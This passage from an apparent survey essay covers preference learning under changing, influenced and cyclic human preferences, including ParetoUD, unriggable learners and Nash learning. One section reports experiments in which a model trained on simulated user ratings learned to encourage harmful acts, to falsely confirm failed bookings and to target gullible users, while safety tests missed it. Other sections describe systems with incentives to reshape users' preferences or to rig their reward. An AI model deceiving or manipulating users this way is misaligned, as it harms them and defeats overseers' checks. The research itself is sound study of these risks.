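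Relearning his preferences every month may not help, because the system has kept him a theorist in the meantime, so he gives the same answers as before. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalised assistants take the preferences they currently infer as their target, so they have the same problem.

Lock-in could be much harder to notice in a therapy chatbot. Suppose a user endorses an unhealthy way of thinking when the developer fits a reward model to his preferences. Training the chatbot to maximise that reward over long conversations would teach it to encourage that way of thinking, even if he would soon have questioned it on his own.

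Derek's case shows the opposite danger, that serving someone's initial preferences can make him lose them. The assistant does what the ambitious Derek wants, which turns him into a Derek who scores each step as a poet at −10. The assistant ignores that score, so it would act the same way even if the score were −1,000.

### When every possible self has a veto

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own attempt to avoid choosing between selves. It accepts a policy only if it is unambiguously desirable (the "UD" of the name), which means that every reward function the person could come to have scores it at least as high as inaction:

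expected total of R_θ under the policy ≥ expected total of R_θ under inaction, for every θ

The condition allows the system to influence a person's preferences, provided that none of the person's possible selves would rather the system had done nothing. Among the policies that meet this condition, the designer chooses one that can't be replaced by another that is better for one self without being worse for another self. Optimizing any of the other seven objectives can produce a policy that fails the condition.

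Inaction always passes, since it is never worse than itself, but no other policy passes for Bob. Normal Bob prefers being left alone to exposure by 110 points, so even a policy with a 1% chance of exposing him once is 1.1 points worse for him on average. That result is welcome for Bob, but it also means Diana's trainer can never nudge her, because her numbers are the same. Any possible self who thinks inaction is the only best policy can veto every other policy, and a system that could change people in many ways must satisfy many possible selves.

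Unanimous approval doesn't guarantee a good result either. In another example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so an assistant can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. Under ParetoUD, the assistant should do this, because all his possible selves prefer that he drink more. But once he is anxious, he scores his days at −5, down from −1.

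ParetoUD and several of the other objectives also require the designer to know what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Inaction is hard to define for a news feed, which has to show something. Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default in one example and admit this is somewhat arbitrary. They suggest that if inaction is the only policy that passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

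### Why changing the horizon doesn't remove the incentive

An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy under it makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would under inaction. The definition covers both plans and side effects, whether the changes are good or bad. Bob's table suggests a short horizon as a simple remedy. A system that looks one step ahead can't carry out a ten-step plan or change someone's preferences for the sake of a later reward.

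Longer horizons make it more attractive for an AI to give up reward now to change someone's preferences. Suppose a news app earns 10 points a day from a reader as she is and 11 points a day once she craves outrage, but loses 200 points in changing her. The change leaves the app 170 points worse off over a month but 165 better off over a year. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for models with two reward functions, no randomness and no way to reverse the change. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough, however much reward is lost in making the change.

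But some kinds of influence increase a system's total reward only when its horizon is short. Suppose a clickbait headline earns 3 points and an ordinary one earns 2, but a reader who falls for clickbait stops trusting the app and earns it only 1 point a day from then on. A system with a one-day horizon chooses clickbait. With a three-day horizon, showing clickbait first would earn 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 points, and saving it for the last day would earn 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so the system starts with ordinary headlines. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

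A designer who lengthens the horizon to remove clickbait may therefore give the system an incentive to cultivate outrage, and shortening it again brings the clickbait back. Carroll and colleagues construct an artificial case in which one kind of influence switches between optimal and suboptimal any number of times as the horizon grows.

### Learners that can't rig the answer

Designers can also restrict how a system learns its reward function. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) consider agents that learn what to maximise while maximising it. Their example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker is easier, so that goal earns the child 10 points and becoming a doctor earns 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child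 scores highest by asking the mother. The child learns nothing from her answer, because choosing whom to ask already settled the goal.

The child will even give up points to get the easier goal. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career follows. The child still asks her, because that brings 9 points and asking the father brings only 1. But asking her is worse under both of the reward functions the child might have. It scores 9 instead of 10 if the goal is to become a banker, and 0 instead of 1 if the goal is to become a doctor.

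Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that prevent an agent from biasing the reward function it learns. A learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the reward function it will learn on average. It is uninfluenceable, a stronger condition, if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent doesn't control. For example, if an agent learns its reward function by asking one of two parents, and the parents always agree, either answer reveals what both think.

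An example about chess shows why the weaker condition may not be enough. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and it earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the goals, so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that its goal will be a win for white, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the goals. (They also prove that any unriggable process is equivalent, on average, to an uninfluenceable one in a large enough set of possible worlds. The equivalent process may give the agent different goals from the ones its designer had in mind.)

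They then trained agents in a small simulated world with a pile of money, a stethoscope and two parents. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary agent learned to avoid asking them. Until it asked, half of its reward still came from the banker's goal, so it went for the money and earned 4.9 points by its own measure. It scored −0.1 by the doctor's goal, when it could have scored 0.9.

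The proposed remedy is to base the reward on what would have happened without the agent. Suppose someone tells the agent to maximise whatever reward function an envelope contains an hour from now. The agent can write one itself and put it in the envelope. If its goal is instead the reward function that people would have put in the envelope had they never switched the agent on, writing its own gains it nothing. In the simulations, agents with this goal went straight to the right object when they already knew what the parent would say.

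People cannot easily correct an uninfluenceable learning process. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable one have to work out a great deal in advance, including exactly what counts as asking a parent.

An uninfluenceable learner needs a fact about human values to discover, but the anchoring experiments suggest that people sometimes have only a range of acceptable answers until someone asks. Imagining a world without the agent gives a definite answer, but it has the same drawback as natural-shifts reward. If an assistant's explanation would have helped Alice see what she cares about, her improved view doesn't count.

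### Simulated users who reward manipulation

Even if an objective creates an influence incentive, training might never find the policies that exploit it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained for safety, and repeatedly had it talk to the users and learn from their ratings. Other language models played the users, with instructions that led them to favor harmful answers in some situations.

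Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds in all four settings:

- In conversations like therapy, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent.
- When a booking tool failed, it claimed that the booking had succeeded, or suggested that the user might not want to travel after all.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.
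- On political questions, it agreed strongly with whatever the user seemed to believe, however extreme.

Most people wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only some users being "gameable", meaning that the model could win their approval with harmful answers. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions portrayed gameable users as gullible or reliant on the chatbot, but the result didn't depend on that particular clue.

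Mixing in standard safety data, even as 75% of the training material, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But it did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was solved. Even without the extra data, the tests often missed the problem, and they showed no difference when only 2% of therapy users were gameable.

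Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the filter could recognise harmful answers, but borderline cases still got through and the model learned to give harmful answers from them.

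These results show that training can find ways to exploit people's feedback, but they are weaker evidence that it can change people's values. A user who believes a false booking confirmation has a new belief, and the therapy users already had the urges that the model encouraged. The undecided users are most like Bob, since they became more likely to take a harmful step and then gave higher ratings because they had enjoyed it. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup was unrealistic. They used no real users, conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training over longer conversations was too unstable to test whether the problem gets worse. They found the same pattern in other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

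Developers of a public chatbot have met a milder version of this problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that predictions of users' ratings were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. People usually gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common, so the ratings favoured flattery. The developers used the predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

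### Governing how preferences form

Experiments with people have produced different results on how long a chatbot's influence lasts. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), conversations of up to ten minutes moved people's stated priorities towards personal concerns, but the shift had receded by the next task. By contrast, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes in moral judgement that persisted for 14 days.

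In the workshop paper *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from the premise that an AI's influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They argue that ParetoUD is so cautious that it would often recommend inaction, and they want AI developers to govern how preferences form instead of only trying to satisfy them. In their model, a person has several layers of preference, from passing urges and practical goals to a sense of identity and abstract values. The model tracks these preferences separately from her beliefs. It also separates what the AI does from the design of the interaction, such as how a menu frames the options, so that designers can see which of the two is changing her.

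The system still tries to improve her well-being, as far as it can estimate it, but it may use only policies that meet five constraints:

- It must not create too much conflict between the layers of her preferences.
- She must not regret the outcome too much when she looks back from the end.
- Her preferences must stay close enough to where a baseline policy would have taken them.
- The factual beliefs behind her preferences must not become less accurate.
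- The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it must keep her options open.

These constraints can distinguish Bob from Diana, which the numbers alone couldn't. Like final reward, the requirement about regret doesn't help, because Bob the conspiracy theorist is happy with what happened to him. The requirement about accurate beliefs can help, because if the theories are false, exposing Bob to them makes his beliefs less accurate, while nudging Diana to exercise needn't mislead her. This is an advantage of modelling beliefs separately, but the constraint covers only factual errors. It would not restrict the chatbot in the charity example that told true and moving stories until the woman valued a cure more highly.

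The limit on influence is harder to defend as it stands. Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between the preferences the person is expected to have under the system's policy and those expected under the baseline, and add it up over time:

total influence = Σ distance(expected θₜ under the policy, expected θₜ under the baseline)

Suppose a music app moves a listener's tastes by 0.1. With daily steps, the change adds 0.1 to the total if it fades after a day and 36.5 if it lasts a year. A lasting love of jazz uses up far more of the allowance than a brief craze, even if the listener is glad of it. Kanwal and Tran add a cap for each step, intended to limit the speed of change. But their formula caps the distance from the baseline, so it would stop her tastes from moving beyond that distance, no matter how slowly they changed.

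The paper proposes a framework but doesn't test it on people or in simulations. It leaves open how to measure each quantity, where to set each limit, and which baseline to compare the system with. It suggests that the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, and acknowledges that no intervention is a poor baseline for someone whose current course involves addiction or violence.

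### Who decides which influence is legitimate

Someone has to choose the baseline and the limits, and by default that is the developer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs in real chatbot conversations that AI has distorted people's values, required a similar judgement. Its classification instructions call for evidence that the user connects a change or a regret to the AI, for example by saying later that it talked them into a moral position. This avoids treating every change of mind as manipulation, but it can't detect successful manipulation, since a user like Bob, who is pleased with his new beliefs, never complains.

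In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. Others worried about bias in opposite political directions, so developers are unlikely to find limits on this influence that everyone considers neutral.

If the decision is left to the user, it's still unclear whether her earlier or later preferences should prevail. Alice gave her assistant two incompatible instructions, and the Russian nobleman asked his wife to ignore his later wishes. A user could instead say in advance which kinds of influence she accepts. For example, she might accept new information but not flattery. The reward functions in a DR-MDP can't express this directly, because they score the AI's actions, not changes from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such meta-preferences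 to the model.

Judging influence by how it works seems more promising than judging it only by how people feel afterwards. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow legitimate changes in someone's moral preferences and ignore others, and that telling them apart requires understanding what caused them. If someone's answers change because she has had time to form a considered view, the new answers should count. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes that systems with more power over people's preferences should meet stricter requirements to disclose their influence, let people contest it, make it reversible and check that people endorse it on reflection.

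Reversibility would help Bob a lot, because he returns to normal as soon as the system leaves him alone. A rule that made the system stop from time to time and ask him again would give him a chance to object in his normal state. Somebody would still have to decide that his answer after the break counts for more than his answer before it, but most people would probably agree that it does. Alice has no normal state to return to, and a break wouldn't show which of her two instructions the assistant should follow.

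## Learning without a single reward function

The objectives for Alice's assistant all represent what she wants as one or more reward functions, each of which ranks every option. Some researchers instead preserve inconsistencies by recording preference cycles, leaving two options unranked, or representing several values separately. Others propose that an assistant follow rules for its role instead of maximising anyone's preferences.

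### What Bradley-Terry does with a cycle

Suppose people comparing three chatbot answers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times in three. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each preference implies a gap of ln 2, about 0.69, between the two answers' scores. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses this case to show that no reward function can fit all three comparisons, for the same reason as with the diner's three dishes.

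The model still produces scores. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that fitting it amounts to finding the Bradley-Terry model closest to the data. Munos, Valko and colleagues show in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that the fitted scores reproduce each answer's average win rate against the answers in the data. Here every answer's average is one half, so all three get the same score.

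This result depends on which comparisons the developer collected. Suppose comparisons of A with B, and of B with C, each appear twice as often as comparisons of C with A. A's wins over B and B's wins over C then count for more than C's wins over A. The best fit scores A about 0.17 above B, and B about 0.17 above C. A language model that maximised these scores would always give answer A, although people prefer C to A two times in three. Munos and colleagues proved that the scores depend on the sampling whenever the Bradley-Terry model can't fit the preferences exactly.

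### Looking for a policy that nothing beats

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and returns the probability that people prefer the first. It can store the cycle as it stands. Since every answer in the cycle loses to another, the method looks for a policy that no other policy beats:

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum of P(π preferred to π′) over all rivals π′

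Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times in three. In the corresponding game, two players each try to give the preferred answer. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. If one player always answers A, a rival can answer C and win two times in three. If the player instead gives each answer a third of the time, A wins against this mixture at a rate of (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 3, which is one half, and so do B and C. The equilibrium is therefore for both players to mix the three answers evenly, as in rock, paper, scissors.

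The mixture also responds gradually to small changes, as an example adapted from Munos and colleagues shows. Suppose people prefer A to B 65.2% of the time, and B to C and C to A 67.4% of the time each. B now has the highest Bradley-Terry score, so a fully optimised model would only ever answer B. If the first figure were 68.2% and the others 65.9%, it would only ever answer A. Nash learning gives A and B about 35% of the time each and C 30% in the first case, and in the second it gives A and B 32% each and C 36%. (In practice, RLHF also penalises a model for moving away from its first-stage version, which softens the jump.)

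Nash learning can disagree with reward maximisation even when preferences contain no cycle. In another example from Munos and colleagues, three answers have Bradley-Terry scores of 0, ln 9 and ln 2, which fit people's preferences perfectly. Suppose the model must give the worst answer twice as often as the best one. Mixing the two in that proportion maximises reward, with an average score of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the middle answer. But people prefer the middle answer to the mixture in 50 comparisons out of 99, so Nash learning selects the middle answer. The results differ because Nash learning uses only how often an answer wins, while reward maximisation also takes into account how far ahead its score is.

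### How training reaches the mixture

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, repeatedly raises the probability of answers that do well against an opponent. Suppose the opponent gives answer A 60% of the time, and B and C 20% each. Against this opponent, A wins 50% of the time, B 43% and C 57%. The update multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of its win rate times a step size, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With a step size of 1, A stays at about 60%, B falls to 18.7% and C rises to 21.4%.

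As C becomes more common, B starts to win more often, and then A. Some standard algorithms keep circling the equilibrium in this way, and only the average of their past policies approaches it. Storing many past versions of a large language model would take a lot of storage, so Nash-MD instead trains the current policy against a blend of itself and the original model. This damps the circling and makes the latest policy itself converge.

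The policy converges to the equilibrium of a slightly different game, which penalises departures from the original model. If the original model strongly favours A, the resulting policy will too. After T steps, the policy's distance from the equilibrium is at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the size of the penalty. If the penalty is ten times smaller, the same guarantee therefore takes about a hundred times as many steps.

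The researchers tried the method on summarising text. PaLM 2, the language model used as the judge, preferred the best version's summaries to those of a standard RLHF model in about 60% of comparisons. The researchers warn that the test was not meant to show that either approach is better, since the two rely on different learned models. The test also doesn't show that cycles contributed to the difference.

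Later work has mostly concerned whether such training works reliably. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that a related algorithm quickly approaches the original game's equilibrium without the penalty, if some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. The even mixture meets this condition. A fourth answer that beat the other three would break it, because the equilibrium would then be to always give that answer. A chatbot can produce a huge number of bad answers, so it seems unlikely to meet the condition without restrictions on what it can say.

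Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, found that methods that gather new comparisons during training may not see varied enough answers, because they learn only about those their current policy produces. As the penalty for leaving the original model gets smaller, these methods' losses while learning can grow exponentially. Nan and colleagues propose adding deliberate exploration, which removes the exponential growth.

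Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, doubt that it is always appropriate to prepare for the worst possible rival, which makes Nash learning more pessimistic than RLHF. Their method starts with an answer from the original model and repeatedly draws a replacement, favouring answers that people prefer to the current one. For the cycle of A, B and C, this also produces the even mixture if the original model gives each answer equally often.

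They also proved that when preferences are close to a single ranking, their method and Nash learning both give nearly the same result as RLHF, differing from it by the same small correction. Most of that correction appears by the second round of training. The benefit therefore depends on how much of the data is cyclic. The choice experiments found clear cycles in only a minority of people, even with gambles designed to produce them, which suggests that the correction would often be small for a single person's preferences.

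### Separating the ranking from the cycle

People's preferences may contain both a ranking and a cycle. Everyone may agree that a correct answer is better than a false one, while their preferences among three correct answers go round in a circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, published a method in May 2026 that learns the two parts separately:

log-odds that answer *i* beats answer *j* = r(i) − r(j) + c(i, j)

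The function r is an ordinary Bradley-Terry score, and c is the cyclic part. The simplest version of c places the answers on a clock face, with A at 12 o'clock, B at 4 and C at 8, and each answer beats any answer less than half a turn ahead of it. If c is 0.8 times the sine of the angle between two answers, each of the three preferences has log-odds of 0.69, which gives the two-in-three cycle.

An earlier method, the General Preference Model, used only the cyclic part. Suppose a fourth answer, D, beats all three of the others. D doesn't fit anywhere on the clock face, because the other three are spread all the way around it. Adding more clock faces solves this case, but Huang and colleagues proved that for any fixed number of them, some cycle leaves no room for an answer that beats all its members. Their own method handles D by giving it a high enough score.

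They then train the language model mainly on the ranking at first and gradually add the cyclic part. On RewardBench 2, a public test of whether a reward model picks the better answer, adding the cyclic part to a small model improved the result by 1.23%. The language model trained with both parts reached a win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that compares its answers with a reference model's. It did better than versions trained with either part alone.

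The method did especially well on the section of RewardBench 2 about ties. But a tie isn't a cycle, and Bradley-Terry can represent a tie with two equal scores. The improvement shows that the more flexible model is useful, but it is weak evidence that the model learned real cycles.

### Three people or one

The cycle of A, B and C can come from three people who are each perfectly consistent.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
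|---|---|---|---|
| First person | A | B | C |
| Second person | B | C | A |
| Third person | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This kind of cycle in majority preferences is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it. Munos and colleagues give an example with the same pattern.

Such cycles may be very common in pooled data. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that a reward model can represent people's majority preferences if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. They also proved that when three or more people each have a strict ranking drawn at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. This holds even if some rankings are more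 likely than others, as long as each has a real chance of being drawn. People would almost never rank gibberish above a clear answer, so cycles are probably less common than the theorem suggests when answers differ a lot in quality.

Liu and colleagues also found that Nash learning gives a mixture of answers exactly when no single answer beats every other answer by a majority. With three people, the chance that such a winner exists shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers. Liu and colleagues welcome the mixture because it preserves minority preferences.

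A more detailed reward model does not remove the problem. Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's error into two parts, one from failing to distinguish answers and one from forcing incompatible comparisons into one score. A model that can't distinguish A from C will miss people's preference for C, but distinguishing them means having to fit the whole cycle to one score. In tests on three real datasets, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Dong and colleagues, too, assume that each annotator has a consistent reward function, apart from random slips.

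Success on pooled data therefore doesn't show that a method can handle one person's contradictions. For the three people in the table, an even mixture is a reasonable compromise, since each gets their favourite answer a third of the time. But the adviser who teaches in three different buildings produced the same pattern on her own, because she always preferred the nearest meeting place. Nash learning would choose her meeting place at random and pick the nearest one about one day in three, while a learner that had access to her timetable would pick it every day.

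An even mixture makes more sense if a person really has cyclic preferences at a single moment, because she wouldn't prefer any other policy to it more than half the time. But someone who couldn't settle on a dish might prefer an assistant to point out the cycle, as Tversky did for his student, rather than choose for her at random. The preference data look the same in all these cases, so someone still has to decide which case applies.

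### A set of utility functions

A preference model gives every pair of answers a number, which is 50% both when the answers are equally good and when the person can't rank them. To represent an incomplete ranking, a learner can use a set of utility functions and rank one answer above another only if every function does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call an unranked pair a preferential gap and cite experiments in which people's preferences had such gaps.

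Suppose the graduate choosing between law and philosophy cares about security and intellectual freedom. She gives security a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and no fact about her determines a more exact value.

| Job | Security | Freedom | Total at weight 0.4 | Total at weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 | 4 | 6.40 | 7.60 |
| Law with a small raise | 10.1 | 4 | 6.44 | 7.66 |
| Philosophy | 4 | 10 | 7.60 | 6.40 |
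| Accountancy | 7 | 3 | 4.60 | 5.40 |

Law with a raise beats plain law at every weight, but how philosophy ranks against each law job depends on the weight. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument, and no single reward function could reproduce it. The set still rules out accountancy.

Keeping a set of reward functions is different from being unsure which one is correct. A learner designed on the assumption that the graduate has an exact weight, with every value from 0.4 to 0.6 equally likely, would average the totals. It would get 7.00 for law, 7.05 for law with a raise and 7.00 for philosophy, and would recommend law with the raise. This is sensible if the person has an exact weight and can't be asked, but the graduate has no exact weight, so a trivial sum of money would decide her career.

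Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention utilities that are intervals or vectors. An interval records only the lowest and highest total, so plain law gets 6.40 to 7.60 and law with a raise gets 6.44 to 7.66. Since these overlap, the intervals alone don't show that the raise is an improvement. A vector does show this because it keeps the scores for security and freedom separate. But without limits on the weights, a job with 10.2 for security and 0 for freedom would be unranked against law because it is slightly more secure, even though law is clearly better at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6.

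### What to do when the functions disagree

An assistant with such a set can act only when all the functions agree, ask the person, or leave the decision to her.

Acting only when every reward function in the set approves is the most cautious policy, but the assistant will do less as the set grows. If ten functions each approve of 90% of possible actions, independently of each other, all ten approve of only 35%. ParetoUD has the same weakness when a person has many possible selves. Waiting for agreement can also amount to making a choice, since an assistant that lets the law firm's offer expire on Friday has in effect chosen philosophy.

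Asking a person how much weight she gives each of her values helps if she has an answer or can find one. But if the learner demands an exact weight, she may invent one, as people did when an arbitrary number influenced how much they asked to be paid to hear an unpleasant noise. The learner could let her answer that she can't say, and then leave the weight unspecified.

Leaving the decision to the graduate avoids picking one reward function over another, but it saves her no effort. An assistant that books travel, orders food and answers messages can't hand back every choice on which two functions differ. It could decide for her when little is at stake under any of the functions. She could lose up to 1.2 points if it chose plain law over philosophy, but might lose at most 0.1 if it chose the wrong one of two trains. Someone would have to set the threshold, which is another normative assumption.

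Someone also has to choose how wide the set is, which means replacing one exact weight with two. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, the firm would have to improve the law job's security by 3 points before the job scored higher than philosophy under every function. With weights from 0.45 to 0.55, 1.3 points would be enough. Her own sense of how much more security would make her prefer law is probably not so precise, so the edges of the set are partly artificial.

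### Several values with changing weights

A learner can also keep a person's values separate and let their weights depend on the situation. Consider the annotator who prefers blunt medical advice when fresh and gentle advice when tired. Suppose one reward model scores answers for frankness and another for kindness. The blunt answer gets 3 for frankness and 1 for kindness, and the gentle answer gets 1 and 3. If *w* is the weight on frankness, the gap between them is

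gap = 4w − 2

If she chooses the blunt answer 69% of the time when fresh, the Bradley-Terry formula implies a gap of 0.8, so *w* is 0.7. If she chooses it 31% of the time when tired, *w* is 0.3. In this model, her views of the two answers stay the same and only the weights change, whereas a single score would have made her look indifferent.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling choices in three stages. People first evaluate options by separate standards, such as health or beauty. They then weigh these standards against each other where they can, and finally decide based on the result, which may leave some options unranked. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom may be able to judge both options by each standard but not weigh the standards against each other. A learner that modelled each stage could record this as the reason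 she couldn't decide.

Reward models with several scores usually add them up. Huang and colleagues point out that such systems still base the final decision on a single total, so they can't represent a cycle. They also can't represent a gap unless the designer leaves the weights as a range, as in the graduate's set.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that changing weights can also reward a chatbot for influencing its user's state. If high scores are easier to earn when she is tired and wants comfort, the chatbot gains by keeping her up late. They consider the method adequate for systems of limited scope. A user could also choose the weights herself by switching between modes, which some chatbots already allow. Otherwise the learner has to determine whether tiredness gives her a reason to want something different or distorts what she wants, as with the commuter whose choice of train depended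 on the order of a list.

### Norms for a role instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against treating preferences as the target. They accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. For a general assistant that helps someone over many years, they propose norms suited to its role, much as a good doctor or teacher follows professional standards.

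They suggest that a good assistant would not claim certainty about what the person wants or assume that a preference in one setting applies in another. It would recognise that some choices are hard, and give the person the information she needs without pretending to know which option is best. It would let her values change through reflection or experience without manipulating them, and it would respect other people's interests. On this account, even though the graduate's preferences are incomplete, her assistant has a clear task, which is to help her understand both careers and leave the choice to her.

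They argue that developers already do something similar. When annotators judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, they usually report how well it meets a standard, not what they want for their own lives. On this reading, RLHF learned a rough version of a norm from people's judgements rather than recovering anyone's reward function.

But norms are disputed too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves call them "oft-contested" and want everyone affected to negotiate them. Norms can also conflict when they apply to only one person. Alice told her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, then ordered it to get her some. A good assistant puts her deeper values ahead of her immediate requests, which favours refusing. It also lets her values change, which favours obeying if she has changed her mind. To apply either norm, the assistant needs to know whether her values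 have changed or her request goes against values she still holds.

A learner also has to find out what the norms mean, largely from human judgements, which aren't always stable. Harmfulness is the kind of standard that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind, yet in the PluriHarms ratings, one person gave opposite scores to two wordings of the same dangerous request. So judgements about norms can also have gaps and cycles.

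Even so, norms have the advantage that an assistant can follow one, such as not lying, without working out what someone wants from her whole life. People who disagree about which career is better may still agree that an assistant shouldn't secretly make the choice for someone. The proposal works best when the assistant can't infer a preference but has a norm to follow.

### Written principles and how to read them

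Developers now use written principles alongside human feedback. Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI has published a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model uses written principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and developers then train it on the revised answers.

The principles have not replaced reward learning. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial on the mathematics of these methods, still describe the standard process as training on example answers followed by RLHF. They also introduce the underlying theory of choice with preferences that are complete and transitive. A developer can therefore write a principle that a model should leave hard choices to the user, yet train the model with a score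 that ranks every answer.

With explicit principles, developers can sometimes avoid having to infer a user's reward function. In the experiments with simulated users, a chatbot learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. A rule against false statements forbids this whatever the user prefers, and a developer can check the chatbot's claim against the booking system's records.

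Other principles depend on knowing what a person wants, which is what inverse reinforcement learning tries to discover. Suppose a principle requires a model to serve a user's considered wishes rather than his passing impulses, and a smoker asks where to buy cheap cigarettes. The principle specifies which of his wishes count, but the model still has to infer which wishes he has from what he says and does, using some assumptions about how people make mistakes.

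Words such as "considered" also need interpreting. It could describe a wish that someone has held for years, formed after seeing the evidence, or would defend to a friend. Language models learn such words from human writing and from further training. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that even strong models had difficulty matching human judgements on subtle moral questions, and doubted that having models criticise their own answers would make their reasoning reliable. Models have improved greatly since then, but even a better model has to choose between meanings when the text supports several.

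A language model can weigh conflicting principles by comparing pairs of answers, but it may switch between rankings, as in the September 2026 study of seven models. Bradley-Terry scores would then average its different readings of the text. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using formal systems of argument, which can keep several defensible positions when none defeats the others. This would preserve a disagreement between principles, much as a set of utility functions preserves a gap in preferences.

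With written principles, much of the problem of inferring values therefore becomes a problem of interpreting the principles. The proofs about behaviour showed that a learner needs at least one normative assumption from outside the data, and a principle can supply one in a form that people can inspect. Alice could read that her assistant will follow her earlier instructions over her later ones, object, and ask for a different rule. She would have much more trouble finding the same assumption in the weights of a reward model. But if the rule said only that the assistant should do what she really wants, reading it would not help her predict what the assistant would do when she ordered fast food.
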